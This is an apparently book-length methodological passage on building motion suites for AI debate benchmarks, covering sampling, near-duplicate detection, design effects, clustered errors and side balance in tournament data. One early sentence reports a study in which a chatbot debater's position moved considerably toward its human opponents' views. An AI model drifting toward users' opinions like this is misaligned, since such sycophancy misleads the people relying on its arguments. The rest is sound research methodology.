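Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling (drawing at random within groups). For a motion suite, this takes five steps: gathering a pool, filtering it, labelling what remains, filling the quotas at random and publishing the rejected motions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of choosing 50 topics for an experiment with 266 people. Most participants debated a topic with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and the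 others read a fixed statement. Participants' opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's position moved considerably towards theirs.

The pool should be several times larger than the suite and come from sources that tend to cover different topics. Jiang and colleagues used debate archives, Model United Nations issue lists, newspaper columns, and discussion sites such as Reddit and Quora. Human debate organisers do much the same. The English-Speaking Union (ESU), a charity that runs the Schools' Mace debating contest, brainstorms dozens of ideas and asks for suggestions on social media.

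ESU's *How you can come up with great motions for debating* then advises motion writers to filter their ideas by asking whether each motion is interesting, gives both sides enough to say, is balanced, and clearly separates the two sides. To test for depth, writers list arguments for each side with other people and rethink the motion if either list is too short. Some interesting subjects fail because both sides would move towards a middle position.

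Jiang and colleagues removed topics that were too technical, out of date, one-sided or purely factual, then scored the rest from 0 to 5 for relevance to everyday life. Whether AI should grade student essays scored 5, and whether NATO should admit Ukraine scored 2. Selecting for everyday relevance makes sense for an experiment with ordinary American adults, but in a general suite it would exclude much of international relations. Removing technical topics would also widen the gap that Ajjour and colleagues found in subjects that require expertise. Suite authors should therefore count how many motions each filter removes from each domain.

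*DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark of how opinions change in group discussions, uses a filter that is easier for others to reproduce. It includes 107 topics on which American respondents' answers were widely spread. This spread is a measurable sign of a real dispute, though only among Americans.

The author then labels every surviving motion by subject and question type. Any rewording has to happen before labelling, because it can change the subject. Jiang and colleagues turned "Should public transport be free?" into a city's plan to pay for free transport by raising parking fees, and the new version is partly a debate about drivers. Human organisers also consider question type. ESU warns that motions on sport, the arts and healthcare still feel alike if they are all about whether the government should do something, and suggests varying the verbs as well as the nouns. It also looks for variety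 in who a motion affects, which the author could record as another label.

A language model can do the first round of labelling on a large pool of motions. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports using Claude Opus 4.6 to sort a corpus of arguments into 20 topic categories. Many of the arguments fitted more than one category. Carbon taxes, for example, belong under both the economy and the environment. Motions can overlap in the same way, so only a motion's main domain should count towards the quotas.

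Once the labels are fixed, a computer draws motions at random for each combination of domain and question type until its quota is full. If a combination runs short, the author should look for more motions of that kind instead of relaxing the filter for it alone. Jiang and colleagues relied on human reviewers to balance domains such as technology, education and health, and they mention neither quotas nor a random draw. Reviewers notice problems that a random draw would miss, but they also let their own tastes influence the selection again. The random draw also gives the standard error a clear meaning, because the motions are a random sample from a known population, the filtered pool, which other people can read.

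Finally, the author publishes the rejected motions with a reason for each. Readers can then check whether the ban on technical topics affected some subjects much more than others, for example by removing half the motions on security but hardly any on education. If the imbalance is worrying, they can run debates on the rejected motions.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, differences between the 50 topics accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in how much people's opinions moved. This is weak evidence that topic choice matters little, because each comparison had only three or four people per topic and the filters had already removed many of the topics most likely to give different results.

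### Diversity and stable rankings

One objection to diverse suites is that they make rankings less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) argued this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, using tests of language and image models but no debates. They treated each benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Their diversity scale ran from zero, when every task ranked the models identically, to one, when the rankings looked random.

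They then measured how far the overall ranking could move after changes that ought to be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task and reduces its influence. For benchmarks that rank by win rate, they added weaker models. In both cases an algorithm searched for the most disruptive change. Rankings moved further on more diverse benchmarks. The correlation between diversity and movement was 0.96 or 0.77 for averaged scores, depending on how they measured movement, and 0.61 or 0.50 for win rates.

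An example from Zhang and Hardt works for debates too. Models A, B and C all meet one another on nine motions:

- On four motions, A beats both others and B beats C.
- On three motions, B beats both others and C beats A.
- On two motions, C beats both others and A beats B.

A and B tie for first place with ten wins each. A fourth model, D, then joins and loses to B on all nine motions and to A on six. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although A still beats B on six of the nine motions. Bradley-Terry ratings would change in the same way, because they rank models by total wins when all models meet equally often.

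The objection is weaker than it looks for motion suites, because "diversity" here means disagreement between rankings. A suite can cover topics from abortion to zoning and still have almost no diversity in this sense if the same models win on every topic. Covering more domains makes a ranking fragile when models' strengths differ between domains, and a narrow suite would conceal those differences. The most stable benchmark in Zhang and Hardt's comparison was a single task copied 100 times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score "while systematically under-covering the target construct", which means leaving out much of what it should measure.

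Their search for the most disruptive change also gives a worst case, which may be far from typical. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a milder test on a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. First place changed in 38% of 10,000 trials when the weights were drawn entirely at random, and in 12% when they were close to equal. The selection of benchmarks mattered more than their weights. The best set of four gave nearly the same ranking as all six, with a rank correlation of 0.943, while the worst set reached only 0.764. If debates behave similarly, authors should worry more about which domains to include than about whether one gets 20 motions or 25.

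Adding motions may not restore stability if the motions are related. *Position* (2026) makes this point about benchmark tasks that share sources and design choices. Varied suites also need more items. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared full rankings of 16 AI systems with rankings from a few well-chosen tasks. The rank correlation ranged from 0.99 on one benchmark to 0.75 on another, and the paper attributes the difference to how varied each benchmark's tasks are.

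Another response is to change how the results are combined. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen et al., 2026) studies pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if more voters prefer A to B than B to A. A newcomer can't affect that comparison. But the results can form a cycle, as in the nine motions above, where A beats B on six, B beats C on seven and C beats A on five.

Such circles were fairly rare in Gordienko and colleagues' main tests. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for random rankings. However, the voters were measures such as accuracy and speed, so the figures may not hold for debate domains. Consistent rankings were more common when the voters agreed with each other. Three measures of accuracy always produced a consistent ranking, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 80.84% of cases. Where the results do form a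 circle, they recommend reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. A debate benchmark could treat its domains as voters and report a shared first place when no single model beats all the others.

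## Near-identical motions

A random draw from a large pool can still select two motions about the same dispute. For example, one contributor might propose banning the sale of location data and another might propose making it illegal, and both motions could pass every filter. Debates on the second motion cost as much to run as debates on the first, but a researcher learns very little more from them.

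A near-duplicate is a motion whose debate would repeat that of another motion in the suite, whatever the wording. Authors need a rule for how much repetition counts. A workable one is that most of the arguments likely to decide one debate would also work in the other, with only the names changed. Motions can meet this test in four ways:

- Reworded: "We should ban the sale of location data" and "Selling location data should be illegal".
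- Reversed: "We should ban the sale of location data" and "We should allow the sale of location data".
- Narrower or wider in scope: "We should ban the sale of location data" and "We should ban the sale of all personal data".
- Different in subject but argued with the same stock arguments: "We should ban boxing" and "We should ban wrestling".

### Reversals and related topics

Reversing a motion swaps its sides, so the model that defended a ban on the data trade now argues against permitting it. In a side-swapped matchup each model already argues both sides, so the reversed motion adds little except perhaps a different speaking order. It can also hide an imbalance. If opponents of the data trade win 70% of debates under either wording, the side in favour of the motion wins 70% of debates on the ban and 30% on the permission, and the average of 50% makes the sides look perfectly balanced.

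Reversed pairs easily end up in suites because researchers often store a topic as two opposite statements. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) lists its debate topics this way, with "Data can be used as currency" next to "Data cannot be used as currency". Someone who copied both columns into a suite would include every dispute twice. Some of the reversed pairs don't use the word "not", such as "do more harm than good" and "do more good than harm".

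*DEBATE*, the benchmark of group discussions, has a looser case of near-identical motions. It turns a survey question about the most important problem facing the United States into two topics, one for international affairs and one for economic problems, because respondents chose those answers most often. The best argument against either topic may well be that the other problem is more important.

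Bar-Haim, Krieger and colleagues (2019), in *From Surrogacy to Adoption; From Bitcoin to Cryptocurrency*, studied how software could find related topics that a debater could usefully bring into a debate. A related topic is "consistent" if arguing for it supports the same side of the original debate, as with bitcoin and cryptocurrency. It is "contrastive" if arguing for it supports the opposite side, as when someone defends a presidential system by criticising parliamentary ones.

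A broader topic doesn't always share the arguments of a narrower one. The annotators rejected "diet" as a companion topic to "vegetarianism" because a debate about vegetarianism usually compares it with other diets. They also rejected wrestling as a contrast to boxing because most arguments for and against boxing apply equally to wrestling. The same overlap makes a motion to ban boxing and a motion to ban wrestling near-duplicates.

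### Stock arguments

Debaters can reuse arguments between related subjects, such as boxing and wrestling, but experienced debaters also reuse them between unrelated ones. For example, they can oppose a ban on a product by arguing that it would create a black market, where the product is less safe and criminals profit. This argument works for both pornography and the organ trade, but it does not apply well to breastfeeding in public.

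*Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) groups such arguments into 37 classes, each with two opposing claims and the motions to which they apply. The subsidies class, for example, pairs a claim about the benefit to society with the claim that "There are better ways to make use of public funds". Of the paper's 689 motions, 70 belong to this class and 35 to the black market class. At least one class fits 87% of the motions, with an average of 1.95 classes per motion.

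Annotators checked 184 recorded speeches against the claims for their motions and found at least one claim in 87% of the speeches, but only 10% stated one explicitly. Without the three most general classes, such as the one about whether to keep the current system, the share with at least one claim fell to 62%.

A shared class is therefore only weak evidence that two motions are near-duplicates. Two speakers may both hint that money could be better spent, yet win or lose on other arguments. Bilu and colleagues avoided one pair of claims, that the policy will work and that it won't, because it would apply to essentially every policy motion. Treating any shared claim as duplication would leave hardly any motions in a set.

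Stock arguments depend on a motion's verb as well as its subject, so counting the domains in a set can miss repeated arguments. *GRASP* (2026), a study of ways to rank the arguments in a debate, groups its 50 motions by theme. The first 14, under technology and economics, include motions to ban AI in schools, stablecoins (digital currencies tied to a national currency), facial recognition in public, and private equity investments by sovereign wealth funds. These subjects differ widely, but a debater could open against any of the bans by arguing that regulation would work better.

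### The definition applied to 20 motions

*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026) studies how meeting size affects opinions in simulated groups of language models. It uses 20 motions from ArgKP, a corpus of human-written arguments. None of the 20 rewords another or exactly reverses one. The table shows the most likely candidates for near-identical motions, with verdicts based only on the motions' wording.

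| Motions | What they share | Would the debates repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise space exploration; subsidise vocational education; subsidise journalism | The claim that public money has better uses | Partly: the case against is similar, but the case in favour differs |
| Adopt an austerity regime; any of the three subsidies | Whether the state should spend less | Partly, with the sides exchanged |
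| Legalise prostitution; make assisted suicide a criminal offence | Personal choice and the effects of prohibition | Partly, with the sides exchanged |
| Abandon marriage; abandon the vow of celibacy | Respect for tradition | Probably not |
| Ban private military companies; abolish nuclear weapons; prohibit women in combat | War as a subject | No |

The three subsidy motions are the hardest to classify. A defender of space exploration would talk about science and satellites, while a defender of journalism would talk about corruption and local news. The debates are distinct if judges usually decide them on those points, but much the same if judges usually decide them on whether the state can afford the subsidy. Nobody can tell which is the case from the motions alone.

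### Finding near-duplicates

The first step in finding near-duplicates is to put all motions into a standard form. The bare topic labels that Ajjour and colleagues used are too coarse for this, because they leave out the action and the side. Bilu and colleagues kept both by writing each motion as an action and a topic, as in (ban, smoking), with about 40 permitted actions. An author can then list "prohibit" and "criminalize" as equivalents of "ban", and "legalize" as its opposite. This method finds many reworded and reversed motions without embeddings, but it misses pairs whose topics have different names, such as euthanasia and assisted suicide. It also can't represent a motion with two parts, such as a basic income paid for by wealth taxes.

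Embeddings help find motions that use different names for the same thing. A program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and lists the closest, which saves a great deal of reading, since 100 motions make 4,950 pairs and 5,000 make about 12.5 million. But embeddings handle negation badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation the higher similarity, and the ninth gave a tie. In a larger test, among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation of one sentence was closer to it than the other sentence was in about 23% of cases.

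Cao's remedy gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same weakness and retrains the embedding model instead. The weakness is partly useful for this search, because a reversed motion is a near-duplicate and a high similarity score correctly flags it. An embedding that placed "ban" far from "allow" might miss it. But the score doesn't show which pairs are reversed, so somebody has to record each pair's direction before combining results by side. Cao tested plain negations, so it is uncertain how well the finding carries over to verbs such as "ban" and "allow".

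Next the author needs a similarity threshold above which to check pairs. The author has to set it using hand-labelled pairs, because similarity scales differ between embedding models. Cao found that most models gave unrelated sentences similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family gave them 0.6 to 1. The labelled pairs should cover the whole range of similarities, or they will leave out near-duplicates with low scores. It is safer to set the threshold too low than too high, since a later check can remove false alarms but can't recover missed pairs. Even a low threshold will probably miss motions that share only stock arguments, such as one on subsidizing space exploration and one on subsidizing journalism. For those, the author can match motions to classes of arguments, as Bilu and colleagues did with software. On the half of motions where the software's confidence was highest, its top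 choice was right 86% of the time.

A person or a language model then reads the pairs above the threshold, because many pairs that pass a similarity filter are unsuitable. After Bar-Haim and colleagues had applied their filters, including minimum similarities, annotators accepted only 49% of the consistent candidates and 19% of the contrastive ones. The annotators were judging usefulness in a debate, which isn't quite the same as duplication, and their agreement with one another was only 0.45 and 0.43 out of a possible 1. Reviewers may answer more consistently if they are asked whether a particular argument for one motion would also work for the other, rather than whether the motions are "related".

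The last step is to run trial debates on the doubtful pairs and compare what the debaters argue. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing arguments, though it was used on essays about the same question. A language model extracts each essay's main argument and supporting points, then labels pairs of these arguments and points as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. With the four labels merged into two, the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 93% of pairs.

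The overlap between debates on two different motions is meaningful only relative to a ceiling, set by repeat debates on one motion, and a floor, set by debates on unrelated motions. If a debate on subsidies for journalism and one on subsidies for space exploration overlap almost as much as two debates on journalism subsidies, the two motions are near-duplicates.

Trial debates have their own weakness, because language models tend to repeat themselves. In 195 New York Times debates, Kim and colleagues found that 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the main arguments from five language models. The models also tended to use general, hedged supporting points, which fit many subjects. Two motions may therefore be near-duplicates for AI debaters but not for people, and a new generation of models could change which motions are near-duplicates.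 Since the suite is for AI debates, the trial should use models like those the suite will compare.

### The design effect

Shared arguments matter to a win rate only if they lead to shared results. The relevant quantity is the correlation $r$ between two models' results on motions in the same group. It is 0 if knowing that model A beat model B on one subsidy motion says nothing about the next, and 1 if A's results within a group are always identical. For $n$ motions in groups of $m$, the effective number of motions is

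$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. It arises because each motion in a group shares some of its random error with the other $m - 1$, and averaging over the group does not remove the shared part. The formula for correlated judges in the first section is the same, with the whole panel as one group.

With 100 motions in groups of ten and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the suite is worth about 36 unrelated motions. The standard error of a nearly even win rate rises from 5 points to 8.4. Carro and colleagues' 100 statement pairs on ten technologies have this same layout. Here is what 100 motions are worth under other assumptions:

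| Correlation within groups | Groups of 2 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 83 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 56 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 33 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 22 | 11 |

Large groups of near-identical motions reduce the information a set provides much more than a few pairs do. Each motion added to a group contributes less than the one before, because the group can never provide more information than $1/r$ unrelated motions, where $r$ is the correlation between results on motions in the group. When $r$ is 0.2, that limit is five motions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the $1/r$ limit for repeated answers to one test question.

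Real suites have groups of different sizes. If group $g$ has $m_g$ motions, the effective number becomes

$$\frac{n^2}{n + r\sum_g m_g(m_g - 1)}.$$

Gu and colleagues used 14 of their motions in the main experiment, including all three about subsidies. With $r$ at 0.2 between the subsidy motions and 0 elsewhere, the 14 are equivalent to 12.9 uncorrelated motions. Even a correlation of 0.05 among the 70 motions in the subsidies class would reduce a suite of Bilu and colleagues' 689 motions to the equivalent of about 510.

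No published figure for $r$ in AI debates was available for these examples, and other tests give very different values. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the average correlation was 0.896. Its thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to tell the three leading models apart.

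*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less reliable test scores become when problems share a source, by drawing many small tests from larger sets. One set contained school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the details. Scores on 100 of these problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, compared with only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Reworded motions are probably more like problems from the same template, and motions that share a stock argument more like tasks from the same project, but only debates can confirm this.

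The formula assumes a large supply of groups. In Qiu's mathematics test, it underestimated the growth in the spread by 13% to 21% because the comparison draws had used up much of a limited supply of templates. In another test, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40, but most of the extra variation disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. An author whose suite has fixed domain quotas should therefore measure $r$ within domains, so that a model's general weakness in economics isn't mistaken for duplication among the subsidy motions.

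### Deleting, down-weighting or keeping

Suppose a suite of 100 motions includes ten near-duplicates about subsidies. Model A beats model B on all ten and on 45 of the other 90, so its pooled win rate is 55%, with an ordinary standard error of 5.0 points. The author can deal with the near-duplicates in three ways.

Deleting nine of the ten near-identical motions leaves 46 wins on 91 motions, a win rate of 50.5%. Before the debates, deletion is the best choice if the author replaces the deleted motions. With 100 motions in ten groups of ten and $r$ at 0.2, keeping every motion gives about 36 effective motions, keeping one per group gives ten, and replacing the deleted motions with unrelated ones gives 100. After the debates, deletion only discards results, and it lets an author who has seen them choose which motion to keep.

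Down-weighting keeps all ten but counts each as a tenth of a motion, which again gives a win rate of 50.5%. When results within a group differ, down-weighting is better than deletion because it uses the group's average and doesn't depend on which motion was kept. An intermediate option weights the group by its effective number of motions. At $r = 0.2$, ten motions count as 3.6, which puts A at 51.9%.

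The third option is to leave the win rate at 55% and report a clustered standard error, which allows for the groups. For matchup scores, Miller's method comes to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on motion $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall win rate, and a motion without near-duplicates forms a group by itself. Each subsidy win is 0.45 above the average. Squared separately, the ten add 2.0 to the sum, but added first and then squared, they contribute 20.3. The standard error rises to 6.6 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 45–65% to about 42–68%. Among the real tests in Miller's paper, the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one for a reading test with about three questions per passage. It was 1.9 times as large for 250 mathematics problems that each appeared in ten languages, which is a warning to anyone who counts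 translations of a motion as new motions. On Arena's leaderboard, by contrast, users repeat prompts so rarely that clustering by prompt made almost no difference in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

Clustering corrects the stated precision, but the subsidy motions still carry a tenth of the total weight. That is reasonable if a tenth of the disputes in the target population are about subsidies. If the group is there only because one source included many motions on the subject, the author should also reduce the group's weight.

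Clustered standard errors also need many groups. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50. Qiu found that resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose, gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. With programming tasks from a single project, the intervals never contained it. Having too few groups is a problem for a suite built from ten themes, but not for one of 100 mostly unrelated motions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups for small tests.

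Qiu instead took the correlation from separate, earlier data and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. A debate benchmark could similarly estimate $r$ from matchups between older models. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one, though individual systems differed considerably.

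All three options require the author to decide where a group ends. Bilu and colleagues' classes overlap so much that shared motions link all but one small class, either directly or through other classes. Grouping every two motions that share a claim would put most of the suite into one group. It is better to group motions by the disagreement most likely to decide each debate, and to publish the groups before running any debates.

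### Variants on purpose

Some experiments need near-identical motions. A researcher has to run both a "ban" and an "allow" version of a motion to learn whether the two wordings favour different models, or whether judges favour the side that defends the current law. Didenko and colleagues show why such tests are useful, though their study tested cultural values and involved no debates. They gave 20 language models scenarios with two defensible choices and varied the role, the topic, the language and the randomness of the answers. The models' scores changed by more than 20% of the scale, but their ranking stayed much the same.

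If debates behave similarly, rewording the motions could leave the ranking unchanged but make win rates hard to compare between suites. To test this, an author could pick 20 motions from different domains, write a reworded and a reversed version of each, and run the same matchups on all 60. For the main ranking, the three versions of a motion should share one score, so that each motion counts only once.

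## Difficulty and the balance between sides

Two motions can have nothing in common and still be unequal tests, because one is harder to debate than the other. "Harder" can mean three things:

- Side imbalance: one side is easier to argue, so two equally good debaters don't have equal chances.
- Specialist knowledge: the debate depends on facts that most educated people don't know.
- Weak separation: the better debater wins hardly more often than the worse one.

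How much knowledge a motion requires doesn't determine how evenly matched its sides are. "Schools should teach that the Earth is flat" needs no special knowledge, but whoever defends it will almost certainly lose. "Central banks should target the level of prices instead of the rate of inflation" would baffle most people, but an economist could argue either side. "Cats make better pets than dogs" is simple and roughly even, but it may do a poor job of distinguishing strong debaters from weak ones if every model makes the same few points and judges vote for the animal they prefer.

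How well a motion separates models depends partly on how balanced it is and what knowledge it requires. An extremely unbalanced motion doesn't separate them. For example, the side arguing that the Earth is flat loses no matter which model defends it. Requiring specialist knowledge can increase or reduce separation. If only one model knows any monetary economics, it may win easily, but more because of what it knows than how it argues. If the judge knows none, the verdict may depend on style. Measuring separation for a single motion takes results from many debates, so most authors have to start by considering balance and knowledge.

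### Testing side balance

Human debating tournaments are a good source of data on side balance, because every team in a round debates the same motion. Tabbycat is a program for running such tournaments, and Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describes its test. The test starts from the assumption that both sides win equally often, called the null hypothesis, and measures how far the results depart from it. If one side wins $a$ debates and the other wins $b$, the chi-squared statistic simplifies to

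$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

The motion in the second round of SISDC 2024, a debating tournament, supported compulsory programmes that simulate poverty and disability in schools in wealthy areas. The side in favour won 26 debates and the opposition won 11, so the statistic is 15²/37, or about 6.1. With a perfectly balanced motion, the statistic would exceed 5.4 in 2% of rounds and 6.6 in 1%. The result is therefore significant at the 2% level but not the 1% level, and SISDC 2024's *Motion Statistics* lists the motion as "imbalanced at 2% level".

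Most statistical tests use one significance level, chosen in advance. Tabbycat tries several and prints the strictest one that the result passes, so some of its labels suggest more imbalance than the results support. Two other SISDC motions, with results of 23–14 and 21–16, are labelled "imbalanced at 50% level". A balanced motion would produce a split at least as uneven as 23–14 in about 14% of rounds, and one at least as uneven as 21–16 in about 41%, so neither result is much evidence of imbalance.

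The label "probably balanced", which a 17–20 result received, overstates the evidence for balance. According to Tabbycat itself, failing to reject the null hypothesis only means there is too little evidence of imbalance. If one side of a motion really wins 60% of debates between equal teams, a test on 37 debates will detect this at the 5% level only about one time in five. Authors should therefore publish the estimated win rate and its uncertainty along with the label. For the 26–11 motion, the side in favour won 70% of debates, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 85%.

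Testing a whole suite is also likely to produce false alarms. At the 2% significance level, about two of every 100 perfectly balanced motions will look imbalanced.

The same test works for AI debates, but two models that debate a motion once on each side produce only two results. An exact version of the test needs at least six debates to reach the 5% level, even if the same side wins them all. Researchers can get enough results by pooling debates between many pairs of models, or by having a model debate a copy of itself, which makes the two debaters equally skilled.

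Speaking order can distort the test. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that the second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in five of six model pairings, so trial debates should alternate which side opens.

In some human debate formats, teams choose among several motions and can veto the one they like least. Tabbycat runs its test on these vetoes too, since both sides should veto a fair motion equally often. A researcher might similarly ask models which side they would rather defend, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues found that models rarely chose against their own opinion when the judge wasn't described, but did so much more often when a description suggested that the judge held the opposite opinion.

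### Nine motions from a world championship

In each debate at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), two government teams defend the motion and two opposition teams argue against it. Judges rank the four teams and award them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so the average is 1.5. WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics* gives the average points by side for nine preliminary motions, each with 64 debates, and shows which motions came with an info slide, a short briefing for the debaters.

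| Motion, in brief | Government | Opposition | Info slide | Government team beats a given opposition team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a player out of a World Cup finals squad | 1.26 | 1.74 | Yes | 38% |
| Seeing the quality of art as subjective | 1.63 | 1.37 | No | 57% |
| A common currency for the Pacific Alliance | 1.31 | 1.69 | Yes | 41% |
| Favouring renters over home owners | 1.57 | 1.43 | No | 54% |
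| The rise of data journalism | 1.38 | 1.62 | Yes | 44% |
| Replacing dominant parties in divided countries | 1.48 | 1.52 | Yes | 49% |
| Friendlier ties between Taiwan and China | 1.08 | 1.92 | No | 29% |
| Choosing to be immortal | 1.31 | 1.69 | No | 41% |
| Harm from international intellectual property law | 1.55 | 1.45 | Yes | 53% |

The last column follows from the scoring. A team's points equal the number of teams it beats, and on average a government team beats the other government team half the time. On the Taiwan motion, government teams averaged 1.08 points. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.58 wins against the two opposition teams, or a 29% win rate against each.

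If the sides had no effect, a side's average over 64 debates would have a standard error of about 0.08 points. The sides' averages differ from 1.5 by more than 1.96 standard errors on four motions, those on Taiwan, the World Cup, the Pacific currency and immortality, and all four favoured the opposition. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one motion in 20, so even motions for a world championship can be noticeably uneven.

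The table also shows that a motion's balance is separate from its need for specialist knowledge. The motion on intellectual property law came with an info slide and ended almost level, while the one on Taiwan had no info slide and was the most lopsided of the nine. An info slide is only a rough sign that a motion needs specialist knowledge, since organisers may also use one to settle what a motion means.

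Averages by side can hide an effect of speaking position. On the World Cup motion, most of the imbalance came from the opening half of the debate, where the opposition team averaged 2.22 points and the government team averaged 1.33. The two teams in the closing half were almost level, at 1.27 and 1.19.

Anyone who borrows championship motions for an AI suite, as Lai did, can look up results like these before running a debate. The results are only a starting point, because they come from human teams and judges, and a language model may judge the same dispute differently.

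### Why swapping sides is not enough

Swapping sides stops either model from gaining an unfair advantage, but imbalance still shrinks the measured difference between the two. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows why. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If $a$ and $b$ are the skills of models A and B, and $m$ is the motion effect, then

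$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = a - b \pm m,$$

with a plus when A argues the easier side and a minus when it argues the harder one. Without $m$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with skills as the logarithms of the strengths.

If A's skill exceeds B's by 0.4 in log-odds, A wins 59.9% of debates on a balanced motion. With a motion effect of 2, A's log-odds of winning are 2.4 on the easier side and −1.6 on the harder one, so A wins 91.7% of debates on the easier side and 16.8% on the harder one, an average of 54.2%. The skill gap is the same, but the easier side usually wins whoever argues it, so skill decides few debates. A rating that ignores the motion would put A about 30 points ahead instead of 69.

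A smaller lead takes more motions to detect. The number required is proportional to the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of the matchup scores and A's lead over 50%. With a balanced motion, the standard deviation is 0.347 and the lead is 0.099. With a motion effect of 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.232 because more matchups end in a tie, but the lead falls proportionally more, to 0.042. A's lead equals 1.96 standard errors with about 47 balanced motions or about 115 imbalanced ones, 2.4 times as many.

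| Motion effect | Easier side's win rate, equal debaters | A's win rate over both sides | Motions needed, relative to balanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 59.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 57.8% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 54.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 51.8% | 5.7 |

Moderate imbalance only slightly increases the number of motions needed. The Taiwan motion's 29% and the 26–11 result at SISDC both correspond to a motion effect of about 0.9, which would require about a fifth more motions. An author can reasonably keep such motions and concentrate on removing the extremely unbalanced ones.

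A researcher can also correct the estimate by fitting $m$ for each motion, or by looking only at matchups in which one model won both debates. In the example, A wins 69% of those matchups whatever the motion effect is, because the effect is added in one debate and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. The 69% describes winning both debates, so it isn't comparable with a win rate for single debates. Neither method can recover the information lost when motions are unbalanced. One model wins both debates in 52% of matchups on balanced motions, but in only 22% when the motion effect is 2.

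Tabbycat's test would also miss motions that divide the judges. Suppose, in the same model, that half of the judges lean towards a ban on selling location data with an effect of 2, and the other half lean equally strongly against it. Each side wins half of the debates between equal debaters, so the motion looks balanced. Yet A still wins only 54.2% of debates, because most judges vote for the side they already favoured. If the same judge reads both debates in a matchup, the researcher again needs 2.4 times as many motions. If a different judge is drawn for each debate, the researcher needs 5.6 times as many, because A may by chance get a judge who leans against its side both times.

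### How AI studies screen their motions

Motions should be screened for polarisation because judges may have fixed opinions on them. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, compared their own debating system, TreeDebater, with the older Agent4Debate. They collected 52 motions from a debate website, newspaper opinion pages and earlier research, and had two expert human debaters rate each motion's polarisation from 1 to 5. They kept 13 of the less polarised motions, including ones on the American debt ceiling, a tax on fatty food and whether couples should split the cost of dates.

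This screening may not have been enough. Wang and colleagues ran full debates on seven of the motions between the DeepSeek-V3 versions of the two systems, then repeated them with the sides swapped. Three people voted before and after each debate. The side against the motion won both debates on three motions, and the side in favour won both on one. Wang and colleagues concluded that when both sides debated reasonably well, the audience relied more on its own beliefs than on the debaters' strategies.

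Four motions out of seven is weak evidence for this, because two equally good systems would split about half of their matchups by chance even if every motion were balanced. The researchers' other comparison is more informative. They gave both systems the same earlier part of a debate, had each write the next speech for the same side, and asked people which speech was better. The effect of the motion therefore cancels within each comparison. With DeepSeek-V3, people preferred TreeDebater's speech in 50% of comparisons and Agent4Debate's in 20%, with the rest tied. In the full debates, 40% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 30% towards Agent4Debate. The difference fits the model above, but the two tests also measure different things, since a single speech doesn't show how well a system handles a whole debate.

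Screening out polarised motions conflicts with the filter in *DEBATE*, which favours topics on which survey answers are widely spread. A wide spread can mean either that many people are undecided or that two camps have made up their minds, and Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the second kind of topic. A motion writer can tell the two apart by asking people how likely they are to change their minds, or by having judges vote before and after a few trial debates.

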